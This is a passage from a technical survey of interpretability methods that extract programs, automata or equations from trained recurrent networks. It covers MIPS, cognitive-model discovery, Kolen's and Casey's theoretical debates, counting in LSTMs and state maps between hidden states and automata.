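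Michaud and colleagues write that the proof covers any binary numbers, not just those in the test set, but in the published code every input has exactly 10 digits. There are about a million pairs of such inputs, so a computer could check them all directly. The proof applies to the program, not the network, whose accuracy they know only from testing. People had to write the annotations, a step they would like to automate.

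### The benchmark

The benchmark has 62 tasks, each turning one or two lists of numbers into a new list. Michaud and colleagues wrote the tasks by hand and discarded any that their RNNs failed to learn perfectly. The results therefore measure how often MIPS can extract a program from a network that has learned its task, not how often the whole process, including training, works on a new problem. Because every network was perfect on at least one large test batch, a program with perfect accuracy also agrees with its network on data like that batch.

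MIPS solved 32 tasks, and GPT-4 Turbo, OpenAI's latest model at the time of the tests in January 2024, solved 30 from the same set. Both solved 19 of the tasks, MIPS alone solved 13, GPT-4 Turbo alone solved 11, and neither solved the other 19. The table groups the tasks by the kind of formula MIPS would need, according to the journal version.

| Kind of formula | Tasks | MIPS | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
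| Linear | 18 | 17 | 12 |
| Boolean | 15 | 10 | 7 |
| Found by trying all short formulas | 27 | 5 | 9 |
| MIPS not expected to succeed | 2 | 0 | 2 |

MIPS did very well on the linear tasks, such as sums of recent numbers, and badly on those that required it to search for a formula. The five tasks it solved in the third group were testing whether two consecutive numbers are equal, absolute value, absolute difference, addition modulo three, and the difference between two consecutive numbers. The program MIPS wrote for the last of these is actually linear.

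The comparison with GPT-4 Turbo was uneven, because the language model received two lists of 10 numbers as an example and had three attempts, while each RNN trained for at least 10,000 steps on batches of 4,096 examples. Some of GPT-4 Turbo's results look like luck, since it found the sum of the last four, five, six and seven numbers but not of the last two or three. Michaud and colleagues wanted to know whether MIPS could solve anything that a language model could not, and they acknowledge that the benchmark can't show MIPS to be better overall.

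The comparison is also out of date. The AI evaluation organization METR has found that the length of the software tasks models can complete has been growing rapidly. The benchmark programs are about ten lines long, so a current model with enough examples could probably write most of them. Specialized tools can still compete on some problems. In *Can LLMs Perform Synthesis?*, Egolf, Zhou and Tripakis (2026) tested GPT-5, which newer models have since overtaken, on four kinds of problem in which a program must satisfy a formal specification. The best specialized tool for each kind did about as well as GPT-5 or better, and ran faster. But the main argument for MIPS doesn't depend on this comparison, because even a correct program that a language model writes from examples doesn't describe what a particular RNN learned.

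### Where MIPS fails

Michaud and colleagues describe two main causes of failure, one of which is noise. In one task, the network reads a list of numbers and outputs the absolute value of the current number minus that of the previous one. The hidden vectors nearly form a lattice, but MIPS assigns a few of them to the wrong integer. A person could guess the rule from the resulting table despite the errors, but MIPS fails because it requires a formula that matches every entry. Michaud and colleagues suggest training on a smaller range of numbers and generalizing from there.

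The other cause is that a network can store information in a continuous variable. In the majority tasks, it has to output the number that has appeared most often so far. A programmer would keep a count for each possible number, but the network's hidden states don't form a lattice or a small set of clusters, so MIPS has nothing to convert into integers. For numbers that are either 0 or 1, the network had one hidden unit and a g 63 units wide. Michaud and colleagues suggest that MIPS could be extended with real-valued variables.

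Other failures don't clearly belong to either group. MIPS failed on the task of outputting the largest number seen so far, although a network with one hidden unit learned it with almost no error. The formula search has no maximum operation, and building one from the operations it does have probably takes more than six symbols. MIPS also failed on addition in bases 3 to 7, where the networks had only two hidden units, like the one for binary addition. It solved addition modulo 3 but not modulo 4 to 8. The network for modulo 8 had 67 hidden units, although the task only requires remembering one number below eight, so the search for a small network does not always find a compact solution. Michaud and colleagues say that many of the failures were close.

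### Later work that reads rules from hidden states

Some later methods still produce a table. *Concept-Guided Interpretability via Neural Chunking* (2025) trained a simple RNN to predict the next character in strings where the words ABCD, GHI and JKLMN appear among repeated Es. It converted the hidden activity into discrete symbols, and a lookup table recovered the input characters from these symbols without errors on the test set. The table does not provide a formula that would apply to a new symbol.

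Other researchers extract equations. *Sparse identification of evolution equations via Bayesian model selection* (2025) estimates differential equations for the dynamics a trained recurrent network has learned, including in an example with brain-scan data. The method writes the rate of change of each variable as a sum of candidate terms and fits the coefficients by least squares, removing those close to zero. The paper warns that the network itself may behave wrongly over long periods or on new data, in which case even equations that fit the network well would describe the brain poorly.

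This problem is central in psychology and neuroscience, where researchers train recurrent networks to predict the choices of people or animals and then try to extract the rule behind those choices. The rule can be wrong because it describes the network inaccurately, or because the network is itself an inaccurate model of the person or animal.

A common test is the two-armed bandit. In each trial, an animal such as a rat chooses left or right and may get a reward. The chance of a reward on each side drifts over time. Q-learning, a standard model of this behavior, keeps a value for each side. After each choice, the value Q of the chosen side becomes (1 − α)Q + αr, where r is 1 for a reward and 0 otherwise, and α is the learning rate. With α = 0.3, a value of 0.5 rises to 0.65 after a reward and falls to 0.35 without one. The value of the other side stays the same.

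*Cognitive Model Discovery via Disentangled RNNs* (Miller, Eckstein and colleagues, 2023) introduced a network whose rules are easier to read. Each hidden variable has its own small update network. Every input to an update network passes through a "bottleneck", and so does each hidden variable before the next step. A bottleneck multiplies its input by a learned number m and adds noise of a learned size σ. With m = 0 and σ = 1, it transmits only noise and adds no penalty to the training loss. Any other setting adds a penalty, so the network carries information forward only if this improves its predictions enough to outweigh the penalty.

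The researchers tested the design on 1,000 simulated sessions of 500 choices each, made by a Q-learning agent with α = 0.3. Only two of the network's five hidden variables kept open bottlenecks. Their values closely followed the agent's two Q-values, except that they were centered on 0 instead of 0.5, and each changed only after a choice of its own side. The researchers read the rules by plotting each variable's new value against its old one for every combination of choice and reward, so the network's states gave them curves rather than code. On data from real rats, the network predicted choices about as well as the best model designed by people and as well as an ordinary RNN. The rats' true rule is unknown, so the evidence that the method recovers the true rule comes only from simulations.

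Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025), in *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, achieved something similar by making the network very small. They fitted GRUs, often with only one to four units, to the choices of individual monkeys, rats, mice and people in six reward-learning tasks. The GRUs predicted the choices better than classical models with the same number of variables. One or two units were enough for most animals in the simpler tasks. Networks with 5 to 20 units did best in the human tasks, which were more complex.

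In a network with a single unit, the hidden state is one number, the preference for one action over the other, expressed as log odds. Ji-An and colleagues plotted the change in this preference on each trial against its current value, separately for each combination of action and reward. Where the change is zero, the animal's preference would stay constant if the same outcome kept repeating. These plots of the network's dynamics revealed patterns that the classical models leave out, such as learning rates that vary with the current preference.

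Two results suggest that this approach can identify the underlying strategy. When Ji-An and colleagues simulated agents with known rules, the best network had the same number of variables as the agent and predicted the choices as well as the true model did. Networks trained on different parts of an animal's data also made consistent predictions. The main limitation is data, since the networks needed 500 to 3,000 trials per animal to outperform the classical models. For one task with mice, Ji-An and colleagues reduced this to 350 trials by first training a large network on all the animals and then training each small network to match the large one's predicted probabilities. Because the small network is trained to match outputs, its hidden states may be organized quite differently from the large network's.

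SPICE, the method of *Automated Discovery of Sparse and Interpretable Cognitive Equations*, fits recurrent networks to people's choices and then searches for short equations that describe how the hidden variables change. In the Q-learning example, the chosen action's value changes by 0.3r − 0.3Q, so a search over many candidate terms should keep only r and Q, with coefficients of 0.3 and −0.3. In simulations, SPICE recovered the structure and parameters of known learning models. For people doing a two-armed bandit task, it found new equations that predicted their choices better than existing models. The equations for participants with depression had a different structure. *Computational discovery of human reinforcement learning dynamics from choice behavior* uses the same two steps, limiting the network's memory to a few variables and training several networks together to reduce the effect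 of noise.

Both methods read equations from the network's states, but only for variables that the researchers have constrained in advance. *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning* (Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues, 2026) goes further by putting neural networks inside a hand-written model of learning. The overall structure is readable because people wrote it, and the networks fill in the parts they left open.

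### Programs fitted to behavior

Researchers can also skip the network and search for a program that makes the right predictions. *Discovering Symbolic Cognitive Models from Human and Animal Behavior* (Castro, Tomasev and colleagues, 2025) adapted FunSearch, in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs and an evolutionary algorithm keeps the ones that score best. A program's score was how well it predicted choices in a reward-learning task. For each of the three species studied, the resulting programs predicted choices better than the best existing models. DataDIVER, described in *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning*, also rewards programs for being simple. Some of its programs' new predictions held up when the researchers re-analyzed existing data. *Data driven equation discovery reveals nonlinear reinforcement learning in humans*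 looks for an equation instead of a program, and its model predicted people's choices better than traditional models on eight of nine published datasets.

All of these programs and equations are fitted to outputs. This is reasonable for a rat, whose internal states are not available in the way a network's are. But two programs can predict the same choices equally well and still work differently inside.

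*Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026) compares two methods, DisCo and GeCCo, that both use a language model to write models of human behavior. The starting model for a planning task mixed two ways of valuing actions, one that learns directly from rewards and one that also uses knowledge of where each action leads. DisCo kept the mixture and added a rule that makes repeating an action less likely after an unrewarded trial. GeCCo removed the weight that controls the mixture and added no such rule. The two methods agreed more closely on a learning task. Both used a single learning rate and let values fade over time, but DisCo's model fades only the values of unchosen options, while GeCCo's fades all of them.

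The choice of method also influences what kind of program is likely to result. *Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026), which compares GeCCo with SPICE, notes that a search guided by a language model is very general but inherits the biases of the model's training data. Equation discovery depends more on the data being modeled, but it can express fewer kinds of rule.

Researchers have also begun to fit programs to neural networks. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) studies wrong answers to ARC puzzles, in which the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of colored grids and applies it to a new one. For each wrong answer from a person or a language model, a separate language model edits a correct program for the puzzle to produce the wrong grid. This gave 93,855 programs for the human answers alone. A program that reproduces a mistake may suggest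 how the solver went wrong. But different edits can produce the same grid, and the method doesn't examine the hidden states of the language models that made the mistakes.

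## Networks that no small finite automaton describes

Any network that runs on a digital computer is a finite automaton in a trivial sense. A hidden state of 100 numbers with 32 bits each can take at most 2^3200 values, roughly 10^963, and each value could be one state. That automaton is too large to use, so the question is whether a small one would do the same job. In *Representation Beyond Finite States*, Wiles, Blair and Bodén compare such a network to an ordinary computer. A computer with four gigabytes of memory has 2^(2^35) possible states and is strictly a finite machine, but they find it more useful to think of it as an unlimited one that sometimes runs out of memory.

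The standard example is the language a^n b^n, whose strings are n copies of a followed by n copies of b. A DFA that accepts these strings up to n = 10 and nothing else needs 22 states: 11 to count the a's, 10 to count down the b's, and 1 dead state. Up to n = 49 it needs 100 states, and no DFA recognizes the whole language. If a network has learned to compare the two counts, an extracted automaton can be correct on every tested string without capturing that rule.

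### Kolen's objections

Kolen argued in *Fool's Gold* (1994) that extraction can produce a finite machine even when the network has none. By the usual definition, two hidden vectors belong to the same state only if they give the same outputs on every continuation, and grouping nearby vectors does not guarantee this.

Kolen's example is a network with three tanh units and no input. It outputs A when its first unit is below zero and B otherwise. Kolen started it from 1,000 points within 0.01 of their center. After one step the cloud of points had stretched in one direction. At step 7 it lay on both sides of the output boundary for the first time. At step 10 all the points gave A again, and by step 50 they had spread over the whole region that the network's states move through. This separation of nearby starting points is called sensitivity to initial conditions, and it is one of the defining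 features of chaos.

A system with a single number behaves the same way. Suppose each step doubles a number between 0 and 1 and drops the whole part, and the output is A below 0.5 and B otherwise. From 0.30 the system goes to 0.60, 0.20, 0.40, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.20. From 0.31 it goes to 0.62, 0.24, 0.48, 0.96, 0.92 and 0.84. The outputs first differ at the sixth step. Halving the initial gap delays the split by only one step, so no two different starting points are equivalent, and every region, however small, contains points that eventually behave differently. When a method examines one step at a time, a state appears to have two possible successors. Kolen thinks that telling a small nondeterministic machine from a large deterministic one on such evidence is probably intractable.

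Kolen also objected that the result depends on where the observer draws the regions. For example, an observer might check a dot on a spinning wheel at regular intervals, writing "r" when the dot is on the right and "l" when it is on the left. The record alternates between runs of r's and runs of l's whose lengths differ by at most one. The records from wheels of all speeds form a context-free language that a machine with a stack can recognize but no finite automaton can. If the observer divides the circle into three regions instead of two, the same wheels produce records with three runs of nearly equal length. That language is context-sensitive, and recognizing it takes more memory than a single stack provides.

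This argument against extraction is weaker than the one from chaos. The non-regular languages appear only when the observer pools wheels of infinitely many speeds. A single wheel produces at most three kinds of run pairs, and a finite automaton can accept any sequence of them. A trained network is like a single wheel because its weights are fixed. An acceptor's output also limits the observer's choice of regions, since a region that mixes vectors with different outputs on some continuation is wrong by Kolen's definition. The observer still has a choice when turning a network's numerical outputs into symbols, for instance by setting a threshold on probabilities.

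Kolen accepted that none of this matters if the network is used only to obtain a finite machine and is then discarded. Even then, Kolen doubted that training a network was worthwhile for regular languages, because Angluin's L* already learns them efficiently. But L* needs a teacher to answer its queries, and a set of training strings cannot do that.

### What robust recognition requires

The main theoretical reply is Casey's (1996) *The Dynamics of Discrete-Time Computation, with Application to Recurrent Neural Networks*, which considers networks that keep giving correct answers when a small error of size at most ε, such as computer rounding, disturbs the hidden state at every step. If such a network recognizes a regular language, its hidden states must fall into separate regions, one for each state of the minimal DFA, and each region must have a non-empty interior. *DTRNN based on sigmoid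 units*, a text on discrete-time recurrent networks, builds on this theorem by defining a network as behaving like a finite machine if every symbol takes each region entirely into the region of the correct next state.

The regions cannot overlap. If two strings lead to different states of the minimal DFA, some continuation must be accepted after one string and rejected after the other. If the errors could bring the network to the same hidden vector after both strings, the network would have to both accept and reject that continuation from the same vector.

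The errors also give the regions a minimum size. After any symbol, every point within ε of the exact hidden vector is a possible result, and all these points belong to the same region. Such a region is at least 2ε wide along each axis, so if each of d units stays between −1 and 1, only about (1/ε)^d separate regions can fit. A robust network with a bounded hidden state can therefore recognize only regular languages, but the automaton may still be very large. With ε = 0.01, the limit is about 1 million states for three units and about 10^200 for 100 units.

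Casey drew the same conclusion about regular languages, but the original proof relied on the false claim that a bounded, closed space can hold only finitely many disjoint regions with an interior. Maass and Orponen gave a counterexample in *On the Effect of Analog Noise in Discrete-Time Analog Computations*. The intervals from 1/3 to 1/2, from 1/5 to 1/4, from 1/7 to 1/6 and so on are disjoint, and infinitely many of them fit between 0 and 1. Casey published a corrected proof in *Correction to Proof That Recurrent Neural Networks Can Robustly Recognize Only Regular Languages* (1998).

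*Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks* (Tiňo, Horne and colleagues, 1995) shows that, even without the assumption about errors, if a network exactly copies a finite machine, grouping its equivalent hidden states always gives the minimal version of that machine. But without that assumption, a group may have no interior. Vectors with different behavior then lie arbitrarily close to every member, and even a tiny disturbance could make the network behave incorrectly.

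In their experiments, with networks of two or three recurrent units trained on small machines, the groups were connected and had simple shapes. When a symbol left the machine's state unchanged, repeating it drew the hidden vector to a fixed point inside the region. When repeating a symbol took the machine through a cycle of five states, the hidden vector settled into a cycle of five points. Casey's theory predicts such attractors, which draw nearby vectors together, whereas the vectors in Kolen's cloud spread apart.

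Kolen's network does not meet Casey's conditions. The regions for its outputs A and B meet at zero, whereas Casey assumes closed accepting and rejecting regions with a gap between them. More importantly, an error of 0.01 changes the network's output within seven steps, and because errors grow exponentially, a smaller one only takes longer to do so. The network also does not recognize a regular language, because a DFA with only one possible input must eventually repeat its outputs in a cycle, and a chaotic system does not. Casey's theorem and Kolen's example are therefore compatible. Neither establishes which kind of network training produces, and Kolen does not describe any training that led to the example network.

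### Computation under noise

Maass and Orponen required only that the network's answer be right with a probability above one half by some fixed margin, and they allowed almost any kind of random noise in the hidden state. If the hidden state is bounded, the network can still recognize only regular languages, however weak the noise. Conversely, for every regular language there is a network that recognizes it without error as long as no single disturbance exceeds a certain size.

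*A Precise Characterization of the Class of Languages Recognized by Neural Nets* (Maass and Sontag) considers networks without that limit on the size of disturbances. The noise is Gaussian, so a large jump is always possible, though very unlikely. For long strings, only a fixed number of final symbols can affect such a network's answer, so it can recognize the strings that end with 0 but not those that begin with 0. It cannot recognize any of the seven Tomita languages. A 0 at the front excludes a string from language 1, for example, however many 1s follow.

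The proof shows how noise makes the network forget. At every step there is some chance c that noise moves the hidden state to a place that does not depend on its previous position, so the chance that any memory of the beginning survives r steps is at most (1 − c)^r. If c is 0.01 and the network has to be right at least 75 per cent of the time, only the last 69 symbols can matter.

For weak noise, however, c is tiny. If the regions lie a hundred standard deviations apart, the chance of a jump between them is on the order of e^(−5000), and no string that anyone could feed to the network is long enough to reveal the forgetting. Maass and Sontag's result matters for analog hardware and brains, where noise may be strong, but it hardly affects a network on a digital computer.

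*Which Regular Languages Admit Provably Correct RNN Implementations?* (Bugaud, 2026) is about which languages allow a guarantee for strings of every length in tanh networks. The guarantee depends on finding a region that the network never leaves, whatever symbols follow, and in which it always accepts by some margin. If a string leads the network into such a region, the network provably accepts every extension of that string. Bugaud proved that this is possible only if the minimal DFA has an accepting state that no symbol leads out of. The language "contains 000" meets this condition, unlike parity. On 42 languages that meet it, Bugaud's training method succeeded in 350 out of 350 cases. On 12 others it succeeded at most 7 per cent of the time, against 63 to 100 per cent for a baseline. The restriction comes from this form of guarantee and not from recurrent networks in general, since Omlin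 and Giles's hand-built networks compute parity correctly on strings of any length.

### Testing whether a trained network is regular

In *Analysis of Dynamical Recognizers*, Blair and Pollack (1995) looked for non-regular behavior in trained networks. They trained a separate second-order network, with only two hidden units and 17 parameters, on each of Tomita's original small sets of strings.

Blair and Pollack's test covers the plane of hidden states with a fine grid of points, treats the network as a machine on these points and minimizes it. This always gives a DFA because the grid is finite, so they ran the test at two resolutions. If the number of states stays about the same, the network is probably regular, and if the number grows sharply at the finer resolution, the network probably is not. This is strong evidence but not a proof.

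| Tomita language | States needed | States at 200 × 200 | States at 500 × 500 | Passes to learn the data | Passes until regular |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 200 | 200 |
| 2 | 3 | 341 | 881 | 600 | Not after 10,000 |
| 3 | 5 | 272 | 808 | 400 | Not after 10,000 |
| 4 | 4 | 2,052, later 4 | 7,248, later 4 | 200 | 400 |
| 5 | 4 | 21 | 7 | 800 | 800 |
| 6 | 3 | 7,123, later 3 | 39,200, later 3 | 200 | 600 |
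| 7 | 5 | 264 | 806 | 600 | Not after 10,000 |

Five of the seven networks were non-regular when they first fitted their training strings, and three of them remained non-regular. After 371 passes through the data, the network for language 4 had learned every training string, but the test gave as many as 2,564 states at the finer resolution. After one more pass, the test gave exactly the four correct states, although the weights had moved a total distance of only 0.004.

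The hidden states of the network for language 5 looked like scattered points with no visible groups, yet the finer grid yielded a real seven-state machine. Clustering methods could miss such a machine.

Blair and Pollack suggest that a non-regular language can be simpler for a small network to learn from few examples. Their training data were very sparse, and they expected that more comprehensive sets might prevent networks from learning non-regular languages. Consistent with this, Merrill and Tsilivis later recovered the correct DFAs for languages 1 to 6 every time from larger networks trained on far more data. Still, a network trained on data from a regular language has not necessarily learned a regular language.

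### Counting in a bounded space

Some networks do more than a finite automaton can because their task requires it. Wiles and colleagues describe networks with two hidden units that read strings from a^n b^n one after another and predict the next symbol. The network cannot predict when the first b will come, but once it has, the network can predict every remaining b and the start of the next string.

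The network counts by moving its hidden vector toward one fixed point and then away from another. With each a, the vector jumps back and forth around the first point, and its distance from that point is multiplied by about 0.78. The first b moves the vector close to the second point, which repels it, and each further b multiplies its distance from that point by about 1.36. The two factors are roughly reciprocal, so the vector takes about as many steps to move away from the second point as it took to approach the first. When it crosses a boundary, the network predicts an a.

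An idealized version starts with x = 1, halves it for each a and doubles it for each b. After equal numbers of a's and b's, x is exactly 1 again. But after n a's it is 2^(−n), so with noise of 0.01 the count is lost from about n = 7. The theorems on noise rule out a robust version because infinitely many counts have to fit into a bounded interval, so some of their values must be arbitrarily close together.

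A network can store a stack in the same way. To push a 0, it divides x by 3, and to push a 1, it divides x by 3 and adds 2/3. Starting from 1/2, pushing 0 and then 1 gives 1/6 and then 13/18. The top symbol is a 1 because 13/18 is above one half. Multiplying by 3 and subtracting 2 removes it and brings back 1/6. The possible values of x form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at ever smaller scales, and each further symbol on the stack makes the gaps between values three times smaller. Jordan Pollack observed fractal sets of hidden states in trained networks in 1991.

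Wiles and colleagues describe networks trained on strings with n from 1 to 11. Many predicted n = 12 and 13 correctly, and one reached 18. Another network reached n = 49 with a training method that keeps a random change to the weights only if it improves the predictions. Wiles and colleagues conclude that these networks learned a non-regular language imperfectly, much as people understand nested sentences but get lost when the nesting is deep. A network that had only built states for each training length could not have handled longer strings. The evidence is modest, since most networks went only one or two steps beyond their training data.

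Ordinary gradient descent often found this solution and then lost it, because the weights have to lie very close to the boundary where a fixed point changes from attracting to repelling, and a small update can push them across. A tanh or sigmoid network can therefore count, but with difficulty and only up to a limit.

### Counting in LSTMs

An LSTM does not have to squeeze its counts together. Its memory cell follows the rule

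c_t = f_t · c_{t−1} + i_t · u_t,

where the gates f_t and i_t lie between 0 and 1 and the new content u_t lies between −1 and 1. If both gates are at 1 and u_t is +1 for an a and −1 for a b, the cell holds the number of a's minus the number of b's. A GRU instead computes

h_t = z_t · h_{t−1} + (1 − z_t) · u_t,

with z_t between 0 and 1. This is a weighted average of two numbers between −1 and 1, so the result can never leave that range, and the GRU is back in the situation of the two-unit networks.

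Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav made this comparison in 2018, in a separate paper from the one on L*. They showed that LSTMs, and simple networks with ReLU units, can count when numbers have limited precision, while GRUs and tanh networks cannot in the same way. When they trained an LSTM and a GRU on a^n b^n, the LSTM's cells visibly rose and fell with the count, unlike the GRU's hidden state, and the LSTM generalized to much longer strings.

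In *Sequential Neural Networks as Automata*, Merrill likewise found that LSTMs work like counter machines, which are finite automata with added integer counters. In 2020 Merrill and colleagues classified networks by how much memory they can use on a string of length n. The amount is fixed for GRUs and simple saturating networks, but for LSTMs it grows like log n, the number of bits needed to write a count up to n.

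Trained gates never quite reach 1, so real LSTMs also fail eventually. If the gate f_t is 0.999, then after ten a's and ten b's the cell is at about −0.1 instead of 0, an error small enough for a threshold to handle correctly. After 1,000 of each it is at about −400. Even a perfect counter in 32-bit floating point stops being exact above 2^24, about 17 million. An LSTM that counts is therefore still a finite machine, but its DFA would need a state for every count.

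This is also one reason extraction from gated networks is difficult. *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* uses simple Elman networks partly because the memory cells of gated networks retain information about the whole sequence, which the paper describes as violating the rule that the next state depends only on the current one. An LSTM violates this rule only if the memory cell is left out of its state. With the cell included, the rule holds, but part of the state can grow without limit, and clustering cannot cover it with a fixed number of regions.

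### Extracting more than finite automata

If a network counts, the model extracted from it must be able to count too. A counter machine for a^n b^n has one counter and three states, for reading a's, reading b's and rejecting. It adds 1 for each a, subtracts 1 for each b, and accepts if the counter ends at zero without having gone below it. The programs with integer variables that MIPS produces are close to counter machines, although MIPS failed on the majority tasks, which require several counts.

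Yellin and Weiss extracted context-free grammars in 2021. A context-free grammar is a set of rules for building strings. The grammar for a^n b^n needs only two rules: a string is either empty, or it consists of an a, another such string and a b. Their method starts from the DFAs that L* proposes when it runs on the network. As with balanced parentheses, each new DFA typically handles one more level of nesting than the last. Yellin and Weiss look for the piece that each DFA adds to the previous one. If the same piece keeps appearing in the same kind of place, they turn the pattern into a grammar rule.

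For a^n b^n, each DFA in the sequence adds one state for another a and one for the matching b. This growth is the evidence for the rule, although it also makes the individual DFAs poor descriptions. The network's mistakes also add states, so the method has to separate these from the real pattern. It covers only some context-free languages, and it recovered the correct grammar for some but not all of the languages tested.

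In the same year, Barbot and colleagues took a more direct route by restricting themselves to languages in which each symbol determines whether the stack grows or shrinks, as opening and closing brackets do. Strings in these languages correspond to trees, and a version of L* can learn finite automata that read trees. Barbot and colleagues answered the equivalence queries with random strings and a guided search. Because the tree automaton has finitely many states, a single counterexample with deep nesting can correct its behavior at every depth. They then converted the automaton into a grammar, tested the method on networks from earlier studies, and described the results as good but preliminary.

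Networks that read real numbers raise a different problem, since a DFA has one transition for each symbol and there are infinitely many numbers. Slimi and colleagues extract lattice automata, which label transitions with intervals. The machine stays finite because there is at most one transition between any two states for each class of numbers that the experimenter has defined. If the data include a move from one state to another on numbers from 0 to 3, and the same move on numbers from 5 to 7, the two intervals merge into one from 0 to 7. The machine will then also make that move on a 4, even though the data contain no example of it.

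Intervals that are too wide can make the automaton accept strings that the network rejects, and too little data can make the automaton reject strings that the network accepts. Neither error occurred in the tests on the numerical Tomita languages, and extraction took a few seconds on an ordinary computer. These results replace those of an earlier workshop version, which contained programming errors.

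The test was easy in an important respect, because whether a sequence belongs to one of these languages depends only on which numbers are negative. Two symbols would have been enough, and the experimenter had supplied the right way to divide the numbers. Lattice automata have infinitely many possible inputs but only finitely many states, so they cannot recognize the sequences in which each number is larger than the one before, which requires remembering a real number.

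## When the automaton mirrors the network's internal states

An automaton can reproduce every answer a network gives without describing how the network's memory works. To say when it does describe the memory, we need to define what it means for hidden states and automaton states to correspond.

### The state map

A state map is a function α that assigns an automaton state to each hidden state. It sends the network's initial hidden state to the automaton's start state, and it meets two conditions for every hidden state h and every symbol x:

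- The transition condition is α(f(h, x)) = δ(α(h), x), where f is the network's update and δ the automaton's transition function. Updating the hidden state and then applying α gives the same result as applying α and then following the automaton's transition.
- The output condition is that the label of α(h) equals the network's output at h.

For the hand-written parity network with one hidden number, α sends 0 to "even" and 1 to "odd".

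If a minimal DFA and a network agree on every string, then a state map exists on all reachable hidden states, meaning those the network enters after some string. To prove this, let h(u) be the hidden state after the string u, and let α send h(u) to the state the DFA reaches after u. This map is well defined if any two strings u and v that lead to the same hidden state also lead to the same DFA state. When h(u) = h(v), the network gives the same answer on uw and vw for every continuation w. The DFA agrees with the network, so it also gives the same answer on both, and because it is minimal, it reaches the same state after u and v.

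The transition condition holds because reading x after u takes the network to h(ux) and the DFA to its state after ux. The output condition holds because the network and the DFA give the same output on u. No other state map is possible, since the start state is fixed and the transition condition determines the rest one symbol at a time.

Conversely, if a state map exists, following a string through both machines shows that they give the same answer. So for a minimal DFA and the reachable hidden states, a state map exists exactly when fidelity is perfect. Its existence therefore adds nothing to a comparison of outputs, although it sounds like a fact about the inside of the network.

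### What the proof leaves open

The proof assumes agreement on every string, but tests cover only finitely many. Marzouk (2020) notes in the master's thesis *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* that two different minimal DFAs with k states each disagree on some string of at most 2k − 1 symbols. If we knew that a network needed at most k states, we could test all strings up to that length and be certain that it agreed with the automaton on every string. We usually don't know such a bound for a trained network. The parity network with a single error, described earlier, passes every test on strings of fewer than 12 symbols.

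The map α may also be too complicated to read directly from the hidden vector. The proof defines α by the string that led to h, but someone who has only the vector can identify the state by running the network onward from it and checking the answers. For Tomita 4, the answers after the empty string, a and aa are enough. This works for any regular network with the right set of continuations, but it doesn't show where in the vector the information lies. In Blair and Pollack's network for Tomita 5, the hidden states looked like scattered points, although a seven-state machine described them.

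The proof also doesn't cover hidden states that no string reaches. Rounding errors or an experimenter editing the hidden vector can put a network in such a state. Casey's theorem covers these states only for networks that still answer correctly despite small errors at every step.

Finally, a map onto the minimal DFA hides redundant states, because it sends all of them to the same place.

### A network that counts modulo four

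Suppose a parity network has two hidden numbers, p and q, each always 0 or 1. An input of 0 leaves both unchanged. An input of 1 switches p, and also switches q if p was 1. The network outputs p.

| Number of 1s, modulo 4 | p | q | Output | Next state after a 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | even | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | odd | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | even | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | odd | 0 |

L* returns a two-state automaton for this network. The empty string and 1 have different rows in its observation table, and every one-symbol extension matches one of those rows. The resulting parity automaton is correct, so no counterexample exists. K-means with four clusters finds the four points in the table. Each symbol leads from each cluster to exactly one cluster, so the method builds a four-state machine without conflicting votes. Minimization reduces this machine to the two-state automaton that L* found.

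The network with p and q in its hidden state has a state map onto both machines. The map onto the two-state machine keeps only p, and the map onto the four-state machine keeps both. The network with a single hidden number has no map onto the four-state machine, because its hidden state is the same after one 1 as after three. A map onto a non-minimal machine can therefore distinguish the two networks, even though they have the same minimal DFA.

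The number q makes no difference when people use the network only to compute parity, but it matters if someone keeps the recurrent weights and trains a new output layer, for example to recognize counts that are multiples of four. The new layer will always be right if it accepts only when p + q is below 1/2. In the network with one hidden number, counts of 0 and 2 produce the same hidden state. All four remainders are about equally common in long random strings, so no output layer can exceed 75 per cent accuracy on them, which it reaches by rejecting everything. The extracted parity automaton does not show this difference between the networks. The same problem arises when a second network takes the hidden state as input, as in a network with several recurrent layers.

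Van Rossem and Saxe also found redundant states of this kind in their trained parity network. They add that different animals may likewise learn different but equivalent versions of an algorithm, and that researchers should allow for this when comparing brain recordings.

### What each family of methods supports

In Marzouk's experiments on Tomita languages, L* was faster than k-means and the grid method, recovered the correct automaton more often and generalized better. This comparison shows how well the automaton can replace the network, but its usefulness for understanding the hidden states depends on where the method gets the automaton's states.

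| Method | Source of the states | What the result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Queries (L*) | The network's answers | Claims about outputs |
| Spectral | The network's answers | How many independent quantities the outputs depend on |
| State merging | Prefixes, merged if their hidden vectors point in similar directions | Before minimization, which prefixes have similar vectors at the chosen threshold |
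| Clustering | Groups of hidden vectors | Before minimization, which groups the network keeps apart |
| Code from lattices | Hidden vectors rewritten as integers or bits | An explicit state map, up to the choice of axes and labels |

Adriaensen and Maene (2024), in *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples*, credit the query method of Weiss and colleagues with a partition that aligns the automaton's states with regions of the hidden space. This alignment is limited. When the method accepts a DFA, each explored region corresponds to one DFA state, but a single hidden vector represents the whole region. If time runs out first, there is no such match, and on badly trained networks the machine defined by the partition was less accurate than the one from L*.

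For clustering, one can measure the transition condition on new strings as the share of moves that end in the cluster the machine predicts, and the output condition as the share of hidden vectors whose output matches their cluster's label. If 10% of a cluster's moves on some symbol end in a different cluster from the predicted one, the transition condition fails for those moves, even if most of the affected strings still get the right answer.

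Marzouk suggests why clusters often work. A function has Lipschitz constant L if it multiplies the distance between any two points by at most L. For an update with ReLU units, L is at most the square root of the sum of the squared recurrent weights. If L is small, nearby hidden vectors stay close. But L can't be below 1 everywhere in a parity network, since an update that always brings vectors closer together can't preserve parity over long strings. The update has to pull vectors together within each group while keeping the groups apart, as Casey's regions also require.

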